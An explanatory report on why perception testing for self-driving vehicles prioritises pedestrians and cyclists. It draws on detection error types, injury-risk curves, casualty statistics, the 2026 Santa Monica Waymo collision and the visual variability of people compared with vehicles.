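# Why perception safety testing for self-driving vehicles concentrates on pedestrians and cyclists

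## What perception testing checks and who counts as a vulnerable road user

A self-driving vehicle steers, accelerates and brakes without a human driver, and it can respond only to what its perception detects. Perception means the sensors and software that turn camera, lidar and radar signals into a description of the vehicle's surroundings. Private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to 8,000 vehicles, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. The quality of these vehicles' perception now matters to many people who never chose to ride in one.

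Roads contain cars, trucks, animals and fallen cargo as well as people, but perception safety testing concentrates on people outside vehicles, especially pedestrians and cyclists. Engineers and regulators call these people vulnerable road users. The usual reasons given for this focus are that collisions injure them badly and that they vary widely in appearance. Judging those reasons first requires knowing what a perception test measures.

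### From the sensors to the brakes

Suppose a pedestrian steps off the kerb 50 metres ahead of a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h. If nothing changes, the vehicle reaches her in 3.6 seconds.

The vehicle's sensors first record the person. A camera measures the light at every pixel, which gives a detailed image over a wide view, but it measures distance poorly and captures much less after dark. Lidar sends out laser pulses and builds a three-dimensional cloud of points from the reflections. Radar works on the same principle with radio waves. According to Mannion (2019), in *Vulnerable road user detection*, vehicles usually carry several types of sensor because their strengths and weaknesses differ.

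Software then processes the signals in steps. Detection finds something and locates it, usually by drawing a box around it. Classification labels it, in her case as a "pedestrian". Tracking links the boxes from successive frames into one moving object with a speed and a direction, and prediction extends that motion a few seconds ahead. *From Camera-Based Sensing to Reasoning* (Zhang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) arranges these steps in a single pipeline and treats detection and classification as its foundation.

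Perception produces a world model, which is essentially a list of the objects around the vehicle. Planning software uses the list to choose a path and a speed, which the vehicle then follows. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (Hoss, Scholtes and Eckstein, 2021) concentrates on tests at the point where perception passes the list to planning. Testers can compare the list at that point with what was actually on the road, regardless of what the vehicle did next.

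The planner cannot brake for a pedestrian who is missing from the list of detected objects, but missing her in a single frame may not matter. At ten frames a second, there are 36 frames in 3.6 seconds. A system that misses her in three scattered frames still has plenty of time to respond. If it first detects her after thirty frames, the car has about 8 metres of road left, less than it needs to stop from 50 km/h on dry asphalt. This is why testers distinguish a frame from an encounter, which is one whole meeting between the vehicle and one road user.

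### Three kinds of error

Hoss and colleagues sort the uncertainties in a world model into existence, classification and state. In an existence error, a pedestrian is on the road but missing from the software's list of objects. In a classification error, the software lists her but labels her a cyclist. In a state error, it labels her correctly but gets her position, size or speed wrong. If it underestimates her speed, for instance, it may predict that she will still be short of the lane when the vehicle comes through. A classification error can also make the predicted path wrong, because prediction often depends on class, and a cyclist and a pedestrian at the same spot have different likely paths. Unstable classification preceded the death of a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

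An existence error is either a false negative (a miss), where the software fails to detect a road user who is present, or a false positive (a ghost), where it detects one who isn't there. Mannion lists everyday causes of ghosts, including reflections, clothes in shop windows and large advertisements that feature people. Software can filter out some ghosts because real pedestrians stand on the ground and a reflection may disappear from one frame to the next.

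Ghost detections also matter for safety, because a vehicle that brakes hard for a poster endangers whoever is behind it. There is a tradeoff between ghosts and misses. Detection software typically gives each candidate a confidence score, and developers choose the score above which a candidate counts. Lowering that threshold reduces misses but increases ghosts.

In a scene with ten people around a crossing, the software might detect eight, miss two, and mistake a picture on a bus shelter for an eleventh person.

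- Recall = people detected ÷ people present = 8 ÷ 10 = 80%
- Miss rate = people missed ÷ people present = 2 ÷ 10 = 20%

The detection rate and the miss rate always add up to 100%. Neither includes false detections, such as a picture of a person on a bus shelter that the system mistakes for a pedestrian, so testers need a separate figure for those. The two rates also don't show which people the system missed. Two missed pedestrians might be adults half hidden behind a van, or they might be the only two wheelchair users at the crossing.

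A self-driving vehicle can fail to detect a pedestrian even when its sensors work and its software runs as written. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles, places false and missed detections among the hazards that arise without any system fault. Inspecting the vehicle for faulty parts will not reveal this problem, so it has to be tested with people present.

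### Who counts as a vulnerable road user

Pedestrians and cyclists are in every definition. Beyond them the definitions part ways.

*Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019) uses "vulnerable road user" to cover non-motorised road users and users of powered two-wheelers, so a motorcyclist counts. The rider of an electric scooter is harder to classify, because the scooter has a motor and two wheels but the regulation does not name it. The EU's expert group on urban mobility, EGUM, holds that a better definition should include micromobility devices, the small, light vehicles to which scooters belong. A powered wheelchair also does not fit easily under "non-motorised".

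In the United States, the Federal Highway Administration's use of "vulnerable road user" has shifted. Its *Ensuring Cooperative Driving Automation (CDA) and Vulnerable Road Users (VRUs) Safety* (2022) includes motorcyclists and micromobility users. Its guidance to the states on assessing the safety of vulnerable road users instead starts from the term "nonmotorist", which excludes motorcyclists, and describes people "walking, biking or rolling". When the U.S. Department of Transportation (2022) announced guidance for those assessments, it named people who use wheelchairs alongside pedestrians and cyclists.

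The Federal Highway Administration's guidance now includes highway workers on foot in a work zone as vulnerable road users. LHSFNA, a safety fund for construction workers, had campaigned for this because many parts of the 2021 infrastructure law give state transport departments federal money only for projects that protect vulnerable road users. According to the Federal Highway Administration (2024), all states counted non-motorists in their assessments, but only 60% counted highway workers and 10% counted some other type of road user.

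These definitions determine budgets and legal duties, and they were not written for scoring detection software. A UN working group has received a proposal to sort road users by predictability. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, "other road user" would include children and animals, whom no one can expect to respond reliably to traffic rules.

Researchers have no standard definition of the subclasses of vulnerable road user either, which Zhang and colleagues say makes studies inconsistent. Their paper uses categories from a 2024 US Department of Transportation competition, which separate wheelchair users, riders of scooters and skateboards, and people with canes, pushchairs or luggage from other pedestrians. If one laboratory counts wheelchair users as pedestrians and another gives them their own class, the two pedestrian recall figures cover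 different populations.

For perception, the most useful definition of a vulnerable road user is a physical one, a person on the road without a vehicle body around them. This mainly means pedestrians, wheelchair users, cyclists and scooter riders. Road workers on foot count as pedestrians, though their clothing is unusual. Motorcyclists also meet the definition, but they ride in traffic at the speed of cars, so findings about people on foot should be checked before they are applied to motorcyclists.

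### Test sets, slices and the safety case

Hoss and colleagues describe a test as having four parts: a criterion, a metric, a scenario and a reference. For the pedestrian at the kerb, the criterion might be that the system detects everyone within 50 metres, and the metric would be recall. The scenario is the street, the lighting and her path across the street. The reference is a trustworthy record of who was there and where.

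A test set is a collection of such cases with their correct answers. The cases can come from recordings of real traffic, staged runs on a track or simulation. Makers must demonstrate safety in much the same settings under the first global rules for automated driving, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026 (UN News, 2026). Developers keep the test set separate from the examples the software learned from, because a good score on familiar images would prove little about how it performs on unfamiliar streets. Recordings let them run each new version of the software through the same scene. Simulation reduces the real-world effort, but Hoss and colleagues warn that the way sensors interact with real surroundings is hard to replicate.

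A slice is a named part of a test set, such as wheelchair users or people at night. Testers need slices because an average can hide a total failure on one group. If a test set has 1,000 people and ten of them use wheelchairs, software that detects the other 990 but misses all ten has a recall of 99% overall and zero on the wheelchair slice.

Some datasets leave out entire conditions, such as night or wet weather. In Mannion's 2019 comparison of public datasets, the Caltech pedestrian dataset had 249,884 images, all taken in one season, in dry weather and daylight, so developers could not use it to test how well a system detects people in the dark. EuroCity Persons had only 47,337 images, but they came from 31 cities and covered all seasons, wet and dry weather, and both day and night.

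Whether that is a defect depends on the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and hours in which the maker intends the vehicle to drive itself. The UN rules require makers to describe this domain in some detail. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an account of the draft by the law firm Sidley, lists what the description covers, from geographic and speed limits to weather and lighting. A robotaxi that works around the clock needs night pictures, while a shuttle that operates only on a campus in dry daylight does not.

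Test results then become evidence in a safety case, commonly defined as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given application in a given environment (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, 2021). The UN rules also follow a safety-case approach, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026).

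Hawkins and colleagues also work through an example of how such an argument connects a requirement for the whole vehicle to one for a single piece of software. The vehicle must identify pedestrians at a crossing. From this they derive the requirement that, at 50 metres from the crossing, the detection component must identify pedestrians on or close to the crossing in their correct position. The neural network must then produce boxes that are no more than 10% larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the whole pedestrian.

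Something can be lost at each translation. The last rule, for example, applies only to the boxes the network produces. A network that drew tight boxes around nine pedestrians and missed a tenth would still satisfy it, so the safety case also needs a requirement on misses.

### Self-driving vehicles and driver assistance

Much of the published evidence about missed pedestrians comes from cars that humans drive. The main example is automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance system that applies the brakes when it detects a likely collision. Under the European Union regulation, the driver must be able to override it. The same regulation defines a fully automated vehicle as one that moves without any driver supervision. Some vehicles fall between these two categories, driving themselves for certain periods while a driver remains on call. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and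 GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the new UN rules apply to systems that perform the entire driving task within their operational design domain, not to assisted driving.

Test results from driver-assistance systems apply partly to self-driving vehicles. Both usually use software trained on examples, and a dark coat at night reflects as little light to a robotaxi's camera as to a family car's. But the sensors often differ. Lidar, for example, was still too expensive for widespread use on consumer cars when Mannion wrote in 2019. The settings may differ too. A robotaxi has no driver, but a manufacturer that can count on an attentive one has some reason to accept more missed detections in exchange for fewer false alarms.

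A track test that records only whether the car stopped also cannot distinguish a car that failed to detect the dummy from one that detected it but braked too late. When a driver-assistance car hits a dummy in the dark, the result therefore points to a weakness worth looking for in self-driving vehicles, but it does not show how often they fail to detect people.

### The argument and its two premises

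Putting people first is not the only possible order. For emergency braking, the European Union required detection of obstacles and moving vehicles in a first phase and added pedestrians and cyclists in a second. The case for the opposite priority fits into one sentence of Mannion's conclusion, where he writes that vulnerable road users are among the hardest objects to detect and run a high risk of death or serious injury in a collision. In the form in which people usually defend it, the argument has two premises:

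1. Greater harm: a missed pedestrian or cyclist is more likely to die or suffer serious injury than the occupants of a missed vehicle.
2. Greater variability: pedestrians and cyclists differ more from one another in what the sensors record than vehicles do, so good results on some of them are weaker evidence about the rest.

Therefore perception tests should concentrate on pedestrians and cyclists.

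The premises do different jobs, as a rough formula makes plain. For any group of road users,

expected harm from misses = number of encounters × miss rate per encounter × average harm per missed encounter.

Testing concentrates on pedestrians and cyclists because missing one does more harm and because they vary more. Variability affects the miss rate, and chiefly how well testers can know it from a limited set of cases. Both reasons are needed. Plastic bags vary endlessly in shape, but missing one hurts nobody. If all pedestrians looked alike to the sensors, testers could learn the miss rate from far fewer kinds of case, however grave each miss might be. Neither reason accounts for the number of encounters, which can reverse the order of priority, since a vehicle on a motorway meets thousands of cars and hardly any pedestrians.

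Mannion's wording is also broader than the second premise. People can be hard to detect for reasons that have little to do with variety, and the first open problem he lists is road users who are small in the image or partly hidden. If most misses happen because parked vans block the view, a test set with a wider range of clothing will do little to expose them.

Even if both premises hold, they only help a developer decide what to test. They don't establish how much a good result shows about pedestrians outside the test set. A test set with thousands of pedestrians may include only a handful of wheelchair users, and the result also depends on the scoring rules.

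## Why missing a person does more harm than missing a car

The greater-harm premise covers only the last term of the formula for expected harm. The middle term needs tightening, because a brief miss may do no harm:

risk = number of encounters × chance of a miss that lasts long enough to matter × expected injury.

Each term differs between pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants.

### How often vehicles meet people, and which misses matter

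In *From Data to Road Safety Advancing Car-to-Pedestrian AEB Test Scenarios*, Petersson, Ryrberg and colleagues studied crashes and traffic to improve tests of automatic emergency braking, a driver-assistance function. They counted the cars and people passing through two junctions with many pedestrians. In Viken, Norway, they recorded 48,856 cars and 2,199 pedestrians, or about 22 cars per pedestrian. In central Stockholm, they recorded 38,824 cars and 9,089 pedestrians, or about four cars per pedestrian. The ratio differs fivefold even between these two junctions, and it would be far higher on a motorway.

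Most misses do no harm, because the vehicle still has room to stop once it detects the road user. A vehicle travelling at 40 km/h stops in 14.4 metres if it takes half a second to start braking and then decelerates at 7 m/s². If a person is 50 metres ahead, the software can fail to detect them for three seconds and the vehicle will still stop in time. At 18 metres, a miss of 0.3 seconds is still harmless. At 15 metres, the same miss causes a collision at 22 km/h, when the vehicle would otherwise have stopped in time.

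So most of the misses that matter involve road users who come into view late. Petersson and colleagues looked at 1,017 German crashes in which a pedestrian walked straight across the path of a human-driven car. The view was obstructed in 41% of them and unobstructed in 55%. Cars can also appear late, for instance at a junction with a high hedge, but they can't emerge from between two parked vans as a pedestrian can. In the 55% of crashes with an unobstructed view, the pedestrian was visible before the collision, so early detection could have helped.

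Cyclists leave even less time to react. Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, has pedestrian dummies cross at 5 to 8 km/h and cyclist dummies at 10 to 20 km/h in its driver-assistance tests, according to a working draft in *Integrating Robustness in Euro NCAP 2026 Crash Avoidance Assessment*, by Palao, Schram and colleagues. A pedestrian moving at 5 km/h who emerges from behind a van two metres from the vehicle's path reaches that path in 1.4 seconds, while a cyclist at 15 km/h takes half a second.

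### Injury at the same speed

Comparing injuries fairly requires data on pedestrians, cyclists and car occupants from the same place, scored in the same way. *Safe speeds* (Lübbe, Wu and Jeppsson, 2022) uses such data from the German In-Depth Accident Study, whose investigators reconstruct a sample of injury crashes. For people hit by the front of a passenger car, it fits curves that relate the chance of injury to age and closing speed, which is how fast the two parties approach each other. Closing speed is the car's own speed when it hits a standing pedestrian, and the sum of both cars' speeds when they meet head-on.

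A serious injury here means one of grade 3 or above on the scale doctors use, which runs from 1 (minor) to 6 (currently untreatable). The table gives the closing speed at which a person of median age has a 10% risk of a serious injury. The sample sizes and ages come from *Determining Safe Speeds* (2025), a review by the Road Safety Foundation, a British charity.

| Road user hit by the front of a car | People in the data | Median age | Closing speed for a 10% risk of serious injury |
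|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 1,242 | 46 | 29 km/h |
| Cyclist | 2,477 | 39 | 44 km/h |
| Motorcyclist | 424 | 37 | 48 km/h |
| Car driver | 7,383 | 39 | 112 km/h |

For the same risk, a driver can withstand a closing speed almost four times as high as a pedestrian can. Seat belts, airbags and the car's crumpling body explain part of the difference, and momentum explains the rest. The Road Safety Foundation's review describes change in velocity as the best predictor of injury severity. A car travelling at 40 km/h barely slows when it hits a pedestrian, so the pedestrian's velocity changes by about 40 km/h. If the car hits an identical stationary car instead, each car's velocity changes by about 20 km/h.

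Cyclists fare better than pedestrians. Lübbe and his co-authors could only speculate that this was due to helmets, fitness and the fact that many cyclists are injured when they fall to the ground. *Injury and fatality risks for child pedestrians and cyclists on public roads*, which used American crash data from 2016 to 2020, also found a higher risk of death for pedestrians than for cyclists in every age group it covered, from young children to people in their thirties.

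The figures in the table are uncertain, and other studies give different thresholds. The data cover only crashes that injured someone, which makes low speeds look more dangerous than they are. They also exclude children aged 14 and under. Age matters a great deal too. For a 65-year-old motorcyclist, the 10% threshold is around 30 km/h, close to the figure for pedestrians.

Later work has, if anything, widened the gap between people inside and outside cars. *Injury risk curves to guide safe speed limits on Swedish roads* (Lubbe, Jeppsson and colleagues, 2024) uses data only on belted people in the front seats of cars with good crash-test results, and adds an estimate of the crashes that hurt nobody. According to the Road Safety Foundation, this put the 10% mark at impact speeds of 70 to 75 km/h for every type of collision, with a lower bound of about 60 km/h. The 2022 study's figure for drivers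 corresponds to 56 km/h for each car in a head-on collision between two cars.

The threshold is lower for pedestrians in the United States than in Germany. Monfort and Mueller (2024), in *A modern injury risk curve for pedestrian injury in the United States*, analysed 202 crashes and put the 10% mark at 24 km/h. They attribute the difference largely to taller vehicles. SUVs grew from 30% to 57% of registered American passenger vehicles between 2010 and 2023, and a high bonnet strikes a pedestrian in the torso and tends to throw them forward, where the vehicle may run over them. At 56 km/h, a pedestrian's modelled risk of serious injury is 52% if the vehicle is as tall as the median car in the sample and 91% if it is as tall as the median pickup. At 24 km/h, the two risks differ by little more than one percentage point. The injury term therefore depends partly on the shape of the self-driving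 vehicle, which a perception test does not assess.

### What casualty figures add

Injury curves show how likely an injury is once a collision has happened. Casualty figures also reflect how often collisions occur, so they come closer to measuring overall risk, although they describe failures by human drivers, not by perception software.

Japanese data show both effects. *Revisiting Older Drivers' Risks of At-fault Motor Vehicle Collisions in Japan* counts the people injured per 100 collisions by type of road user. When the driver at fault was a woman, every 100 collisions injured 73.0 occupants of the other car and 10.4 pedestrians, but killed or seriously injured 1.3 occupants and 2.1 pedestrians. That is about one pedestrian killed or seriously injured for every five injured, compared with one car occupant for every 56, one cyclist for every twelve and one motorcyclist for every seven.

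The sum should also include car occupants hurt in the vehicle at fault. The same collisions killed or seriously injured 0.7 drivers at fault and 0.3 of their passengers, which brings the total for car occupants to 2.3, slightly above pedestrians. Pedestrians and cyclists together come to 3.5. On Japanese roads, then, the greater severity of pedestrian and cyclist injuries outweighs the greater number of car occupants, though by less than injury curves alone would suggest.

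Road crashes killed 1.16 million people worldwide in 2025, according to WHO's *Road deaths fall by 21% globally but stronger action is needed* (2026). Nearly a third of them were motorcyclists, and more than half were walking, cycling or on a motorcycle, as Channel Africa reported from the same release. In the European Union, car occupants account for 44% of road deaths, users of powered two-wheelers for 21%, pedestrians for 18% and cyclists for 9%, according to the European Commission's *EU road deaths drop by 3% in 2025*. In the United States, more than 7,500 people were killed while walking in 2022, according to Smart Growth America. Its *Pedestrian deaths often occur at safe speeds* adds that the crashes most dangerous to vehicle occupants typically happen at much higher speeds.

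These shares support a focus on pedestrians and cyclists less strongly than they seem to. The WHO's figure is "more than half" only because it includes motorcyclists, and in the EU pedestrians and cyclists make up 27% of deaths, well below the share of car occupants. But the car occupant share also includes crashes that don't involve a failure to detect another road user, such as when a driver leaves the road and hits a tree.

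### What a delay of 0.3 seconds costs

If the vehicle in the earlier example is travelling at 40 km/h and a person is 12 metres ahead, the person is within its stopping distance. The vehicle cannot avoid hitting them, and braking can only reduce the impact speed.

At 40 km/h the vehicle covers 11.1 metres a second. During its half-second delay it travels 5.6 metres, which leaves 6.4 metres for braking. The speed at impact follows from

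impact speed² = initial speed² − 2 × deceleration × braking distance.

With speeds in metres per second, the square of the final speed is 11.1² − 2 × 7 × 6.4, or about 34. The final speed is therefore 5.8 metres per second, about 21 km/h.

If the software recognises the person 0.3 seconds later, it has missed three frames in a row at ten frames a second. The vehicle travels another 3.3 metres at full speed and has only 3.1 metres left to brake. It hits the person at about 32 km/h.

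Monfort and Mueller publish a formula that turns these speeds into risks. For a pedestrian of average age and a vehicle of average height in their sample, it reduces to

risk of serious injury = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−z), where z = −0.460 + 0.091 × (impact speed in km/h − 42.79).

Each extra km/h multiplies the odds of serious injury by about 1.1. Their separate formula for deaths has the same form.

| When the software recognises the person | Distance left for braking | Impact speed | Risk of serious injury or death | Risk of death |
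|---|---|---|---|---|
| At once | 6.4 m | 21 km/h | 8% | 0.3% |
| 0.3 seconds late | 3.1 m | 32 km/h | 19% | 1% |
| 0.6 seconds late, or never | 0 m | 40 km/h | 33% | 3% |

The short delay more than doubles the risk of serious injury and roughly quadruples the risk of death. For a 70-year-old, the same formula gives a serious injury risk of roughly 16% without the delay and 35% with it. The German curve supports the main point, since its 10% mark for pedestrians, 29 km/h, lies between the two impact speeds.

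The percentages are less exact than they look. The American sample is small, and Monfort and Mueller weighted it to match police-reported crashes. This leaves out unreported collisions, so the 8% is probably too high. The ratio between the rows is more reliable than any single figure.

If a stationary car stands 12 metres ahead instead, the vehicle hits it at the same speeds. For the occupants of both cars, these speeds are far below the 112 km/h at which a driver's risk reaches 10% on the German curve. That curve covers frontal impacts, and the Road Safety Foundation notes that the limited evidence on rear-end collisions suggests people tolerate even higher speeds in those. In city traffic, a pedestrian can therefore suffer a broken pelvis from a delay that would only dent a car's boot.

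The starting speed in this example is realistic. In 471 reconstructed German crashes, Petersson and colleagues found that cars averaged 37 km/h two seconds before hitting a pedestrian who crossed from the right, and 44 km/h when the pedestrian came from the left. The cars had slowed by only 4 to 5 km/h by the time of impact.

### The collision in Santa Monica

In January 2026, a self-driving vehicle in California hit a person even though, according to the company, it had detected her.

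The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, published its preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). At about 8:30 am on 23 January, an empty Waymo robotaxi had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school and turned into 24th Street. The weather was clear and the road dry. Five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The robotaxi was travelling at 17 mph (27 km/h). It braked but struck her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

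Five days later, Waymo said that its technology "immediately detected the individual as soon as they began to emerge" (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). According to Waymo, the vehicle then braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph (10 km/h) before contact. The NTSB's preliminary findings confirm the 17 mph and the braking, but they don't include when the vehicle detected the person or how fast it was going at impact.

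Waymo also said that a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit the girl at about 14 mph (23 km/h). That figure comes from the company's own model, which it describes as peer-reviewed. If both drivers brake at 7 metres per second squared, as in the example above, the human would only have to brake about 0.3 seconds later to hit her at 14 mph instead of 6, which is a plausible advantage for a computer. But the comparison starts both drivers in the same situation, so it doesn't address whether a careful person would have been driving more slowly past a queue of parents at a school. It could also make human drivers look safer than they are. Riggs, an academic at the University of San Francisco, told KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School* that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit, unlike many people in school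 zones, and that the collision would have been much more severe at a higher speed.

The case is most instructive about speed. The collision happened in a school zone with a 25 mph limit, about 12 metres past the end of a 15 mph stretch. Suppose the robotaxi took half a second to respond and then braked at 7 metres per second squared. It would have travelled 3.8 metres before braking and another 3.6 metres while slowing from 17 to 6 mph, so the girl would have come into view about 7.4 metres ahead. If the software had detected her at that same moment but the vehicle had been travelling at 15 mph, it would have stopped in 6.6 metres, just short of her. With the same detection at 25 mph, which was legal at that spot, it would have hit her at about 22 mph (36 km/h). Investigators have not published the distances, so these figures are only an illustration.

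In its review, the Road Safety Foundation recommends an even lower maximum speed of 10 mph around schools in Britain, so that people can survive collisions there without life-changing injury.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American vehicle safety regulator, opened its inquiry with *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026). The inquiry covers whether the vehicle "exercised appropriate caution" given the nearby school, the time of day and the presence of young pedestrians, as well as the vehicle's intended behaviour around schools and Waymo's response after the impact. The document does not raise the question of whether the software detected the child late. Perception is still relevant to caution, because a vehicle that detects children on the pavement can slow down before another one runs out from behind a car. NHTSA reported that a crossing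 guard and other children were nearby.

Neither agency's document contains a finding of fault. When the NTSB released its preliminary findings on 3 March 2026, it was still investigating all aspects of the crash and had not determined a probable cause. NHTSA's document, dated 28 January, only opens an evaluation. In November 2026 NHTSA opened a separate query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over violations around school buses, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The school bus cases concern a vehicle's duty to stop, which protects children whom drivers and sensors cannot yet see.

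The Santa Monica case shows a limit to what better detection can achieve. If Waymo's account is right, a test that scores only visible people would count the encounter as a success. The injury curves don't help judge the outcome, because the German and American studies both left out children of the girl's age.

### Trucks, motorcyclists and fast roads

The argument so far for prioritising people in testing depends on city speeds. A vehicle on a motorway may meet no pedestrians all day, and the most dangerous thing it can miss there may be a stationary truck.

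When a car runs into a truck, the truck hardly moves, so the car undergoes nearly all of the change in velocity and its occupants go from full speed to nearly zero. The Road Safety Foundation reports older British estimates, based on crashes from 2000 to 2009, of a belted driver's risk of death in a frontal impact. The risk rises from 3% at a 30 mph change in velocity to 17% at 40 mph, 60% at 50 mph and 92% at 60 mph (97 km/h). In the same research, a pedestrian's estimated risk of death was 7% at an impact speed of 30 mph and 31% at 40 mph.

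At equal speeds the pedestrian is still worse off, but vehicles generally hit trucks at higher speeds than they hit pedestrians. On these figures, a driver who hits a stationary truck at 60 mph is thirteen times as likely to die as a pedestrian hit at 30 mph. Modern cars protect their occupants better than those in the British data, so thirteen is probably too high. A robotaxi may carry several passengers, which would put more people at risk. It may also be empty, as in Santa Monica, and then the collision endangers only whoever is in the truck.

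Driver-assistance tests offer only partial guidance on this danger. Euro NCAP's working draft for 2026 runs its crossing pedestrian and cyclist tests at 10 to 60 km/h, and its tests with a moving or braking vehicle ahead at up to 130 km/h. For a stationary vehicle ahead, including a truck, the tests check for automatic braking only from 10 to 50 km/h, and for a warning from 55 to 80 km/h. That makes sense when a driver can act on the warning, but a self-driving vehicle has nobody to warn, so its maker has to supply the evidence for automatic braking at higher speeds.

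On the German curve, motorcyclists reach the 10% mark at 48 km/h, close to the speed for cyclists, but they also ride on fast roads where nobody walks or cycles. They account for more EU deaths than pedestrians do. Anyone who prioritizes pedestrians and cyclists because collisions hurt them badly has the same reason to include motorcyclists.

The answer to this objection is that priority depends on the operational design domain. The Brussels Times' *EU road deaths drop slightly in 2025* (2026) reports that in 2024, 53% of EU road deaths occurred on rural roads, 38% in urban areas and 8% on motorways. In urban areas, 70% of those killed were pedestrians, cyclists, riders of powered two-wheelers or users of devices such as e-scooters. Combined with the Commission's shares for all roads, this implies that the same groups made up a little over a third of deaths outside urban areas.

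A robotaxi confined to city streets at 40 or 50 km/h meets many pedestrians and cyclists, often at short range. Failing to detect one can cause a serious injury, while failing to detect a car usually leads only to a repair bill. For this vehicle, the greater harm from missing a person justifies testing pedestrian and cyclist detection first. For a truck that drives itself only between motorway junctions, there is a stronger case for starting with stationary vehicles and motorcyclists.

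Pedestrians still matter in motorway testing, because drivers get out of broken-down cars and road crews work beside live lanes. Monfort and Mueller's curve reaches a 90% risk of death at 86 km/h, so at motorway speed, failing to detect either a pedestrian or a truck is likely to be fatal. Because the expected injury hardly differs, testing priority depends on how often the vehicle meets each and how likely it is to miss them. A company that extends a city service onto motorways has to set its priorities again, because results from slow streets full of pedestrians are weak evidence of how well the vehicle detects a stopped truck at 100 km/h.

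## Why people vary more in appearance than vehicles

Testers should put people in a test set because missing a person does more harm than missing a vehicle. They need many different people in it because people vary more in appearance than vehicles do.

Researchers tend to state, without elaborating, that people vary more in appearance than vehicles do. *PCICF* (Gu, Cabrero-Daniel and colleagues, 2026), a paper on classifying pedestrian crossings, describes pedestrians' behaviour and appearance as less predictable than those of other road users. Zhang and colleagues list "high variability in appearance and motion" first among the difficulties in sensing pedestrians. Neither paper measures how much more people vary than vehicles do, so the comparison has to be made feature by feature.

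### Bodies, clothes and carried objects

A pedestrian's outline changes with every step. Seen from the side, an adult's feet spread about 70 centimetres apart and come together again in roughly half a second, so a camera running at ten frames a second records about five different silhouettes per step. People also run, crouch to tie a shoe and bend over to talk to a child. A car's doors and boot lid stay shut in moving traffic, so its image changes from one frame to the next mainly because the car or the camera has moved.

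People also differ in size and proportions. A toddler is less than half the height of a tall adult and has a proportionally larger head. ISO 8800, a standard on artificial intelligence in road vehicles, calls for diverse training and test data, and Gu and colleagues give size, age and pose as examples of this diversity.

Clothing also changes a person's outline, whereas paint changes only a car's colour. A long coat hides the legs, a hood hides the shape of the head, and a grey jacket may blend into a grey wall. Clothing can also make different groups look alike. Mannion points out that cyclists, construction workers and police officers all wear high-visibility clothing, and that uniforms differ between countries. A vehicle that has to obey a police officer's hand signals must therefore tell the officer from a passer-by in a yellow jacket.

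People also vary in what they carry or push. Zhang and colleagues group canes, crutches, walking frames, pushchairs, umbrellas, cardboard boxes and luggage together because they cause similar problems. Each adds an unusual shape to the body or covers the middle of it, and software often classifies the person as background or gives them the wrong label. An umbrella held low hides the head and shoulders. When someone carries a large box, the camera may see little more than the box and their legs.

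Wheelchair users have a lower outline than people who are standing. According to the same review, this can lead software to miss them or confuse them with small vehicles or fixed obstacles. Manual and powered chairs also look different from each other, and a powered chair may hide most of the user's legs.

People also form groups, and Gu and colleagues note that YOLO, a widely used family of detection programs, is relatively weak at separating objects that are close together. If it draws one box around a parent and a child, the vehicle can still brake for them, but its prediction software tracks them as one object and cannot predict that the child will run ahead. Cars also overlap in images, especially in queues, but lanes and solid bodies keep them farther apart on the road than two people sharing an umbrella.

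### Cyclists as rider and machine

A cyclist's outline depends heavily on where the camera is. A typical bicycle is about 1.8 metres long and its handlebars are about 0.6 metres wide, so a cyclist's outline is about a third as wide from behind as from the side.

Cars and cyclists both look wider from the side than from behind, in much the same proportion. A car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide looks two and a half times as wide from the side. Cyclists vary more because of what fills their outline. A car is a closed box from every direction, while a bicycle seen from the side is mostly thin tubes with the street showing between them. From behind, the camera records mainly the rider's back, and the rider may sit upright on a city bicycle or bend low over a racing one. Child seats, panniers and trailers add further shapes.

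Zhang and colleagues note that helmets and bicycle frames cover parts of the rider, and that cyclists can be confused with motorcycles and scooters. Scooter riders are also hard to tell from pedestrians, because they stand upright and the scooter is small. Labeling a scooter rider as a pedestrian can matter even when the bounding box is correct, because a scooter travels much farther in two seconds than a walker does.

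Gu and colleagues take an example from ISO 21448, a standard on hazards that arise without a system fault. Detection software might ignore a person on a skateboard because that person moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data, even though the person's outline could be ordinary. A test set that varies only clothing and body shape would not reveal the problem.

### What keeps vehicles alike

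Factories build thousands of nearly identical copies of each car model, and dealers in one country sell a few hundred models at a time. Testers can list those models in advance, but they cannot list the people who will cross a given street.

The law further limits how much vehicles vary in appearance. In the European Union, a maker needs approval for each type of car before selling it. Directive 96/53/EC limits trucks that cross EU borders to a height of 4 metres and, in most cases, a width of 2.55 metres. UN Regulation 48 specifies which lamps a vehicle carries, their colours and their positions. Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard 108 does the same in the United States. It requires a car to have red tail lamps and brake lamps on both sides at the rear, another brake lamp higher up, and reflectors that still work when the car is parked with its lights off. Large trailers need strips of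 red and white reflective material. Number plates add a flat rectangle of standard size to the back of nearly every car.

Bicycles fall between cars and pedestrians. American rules require makers to fit reflectors to the front, rear and pedals of new bicycles, though riders can remove them or let them get dirty. Few countries require pedestrians to wear a reflector, but Estonia does after dark.

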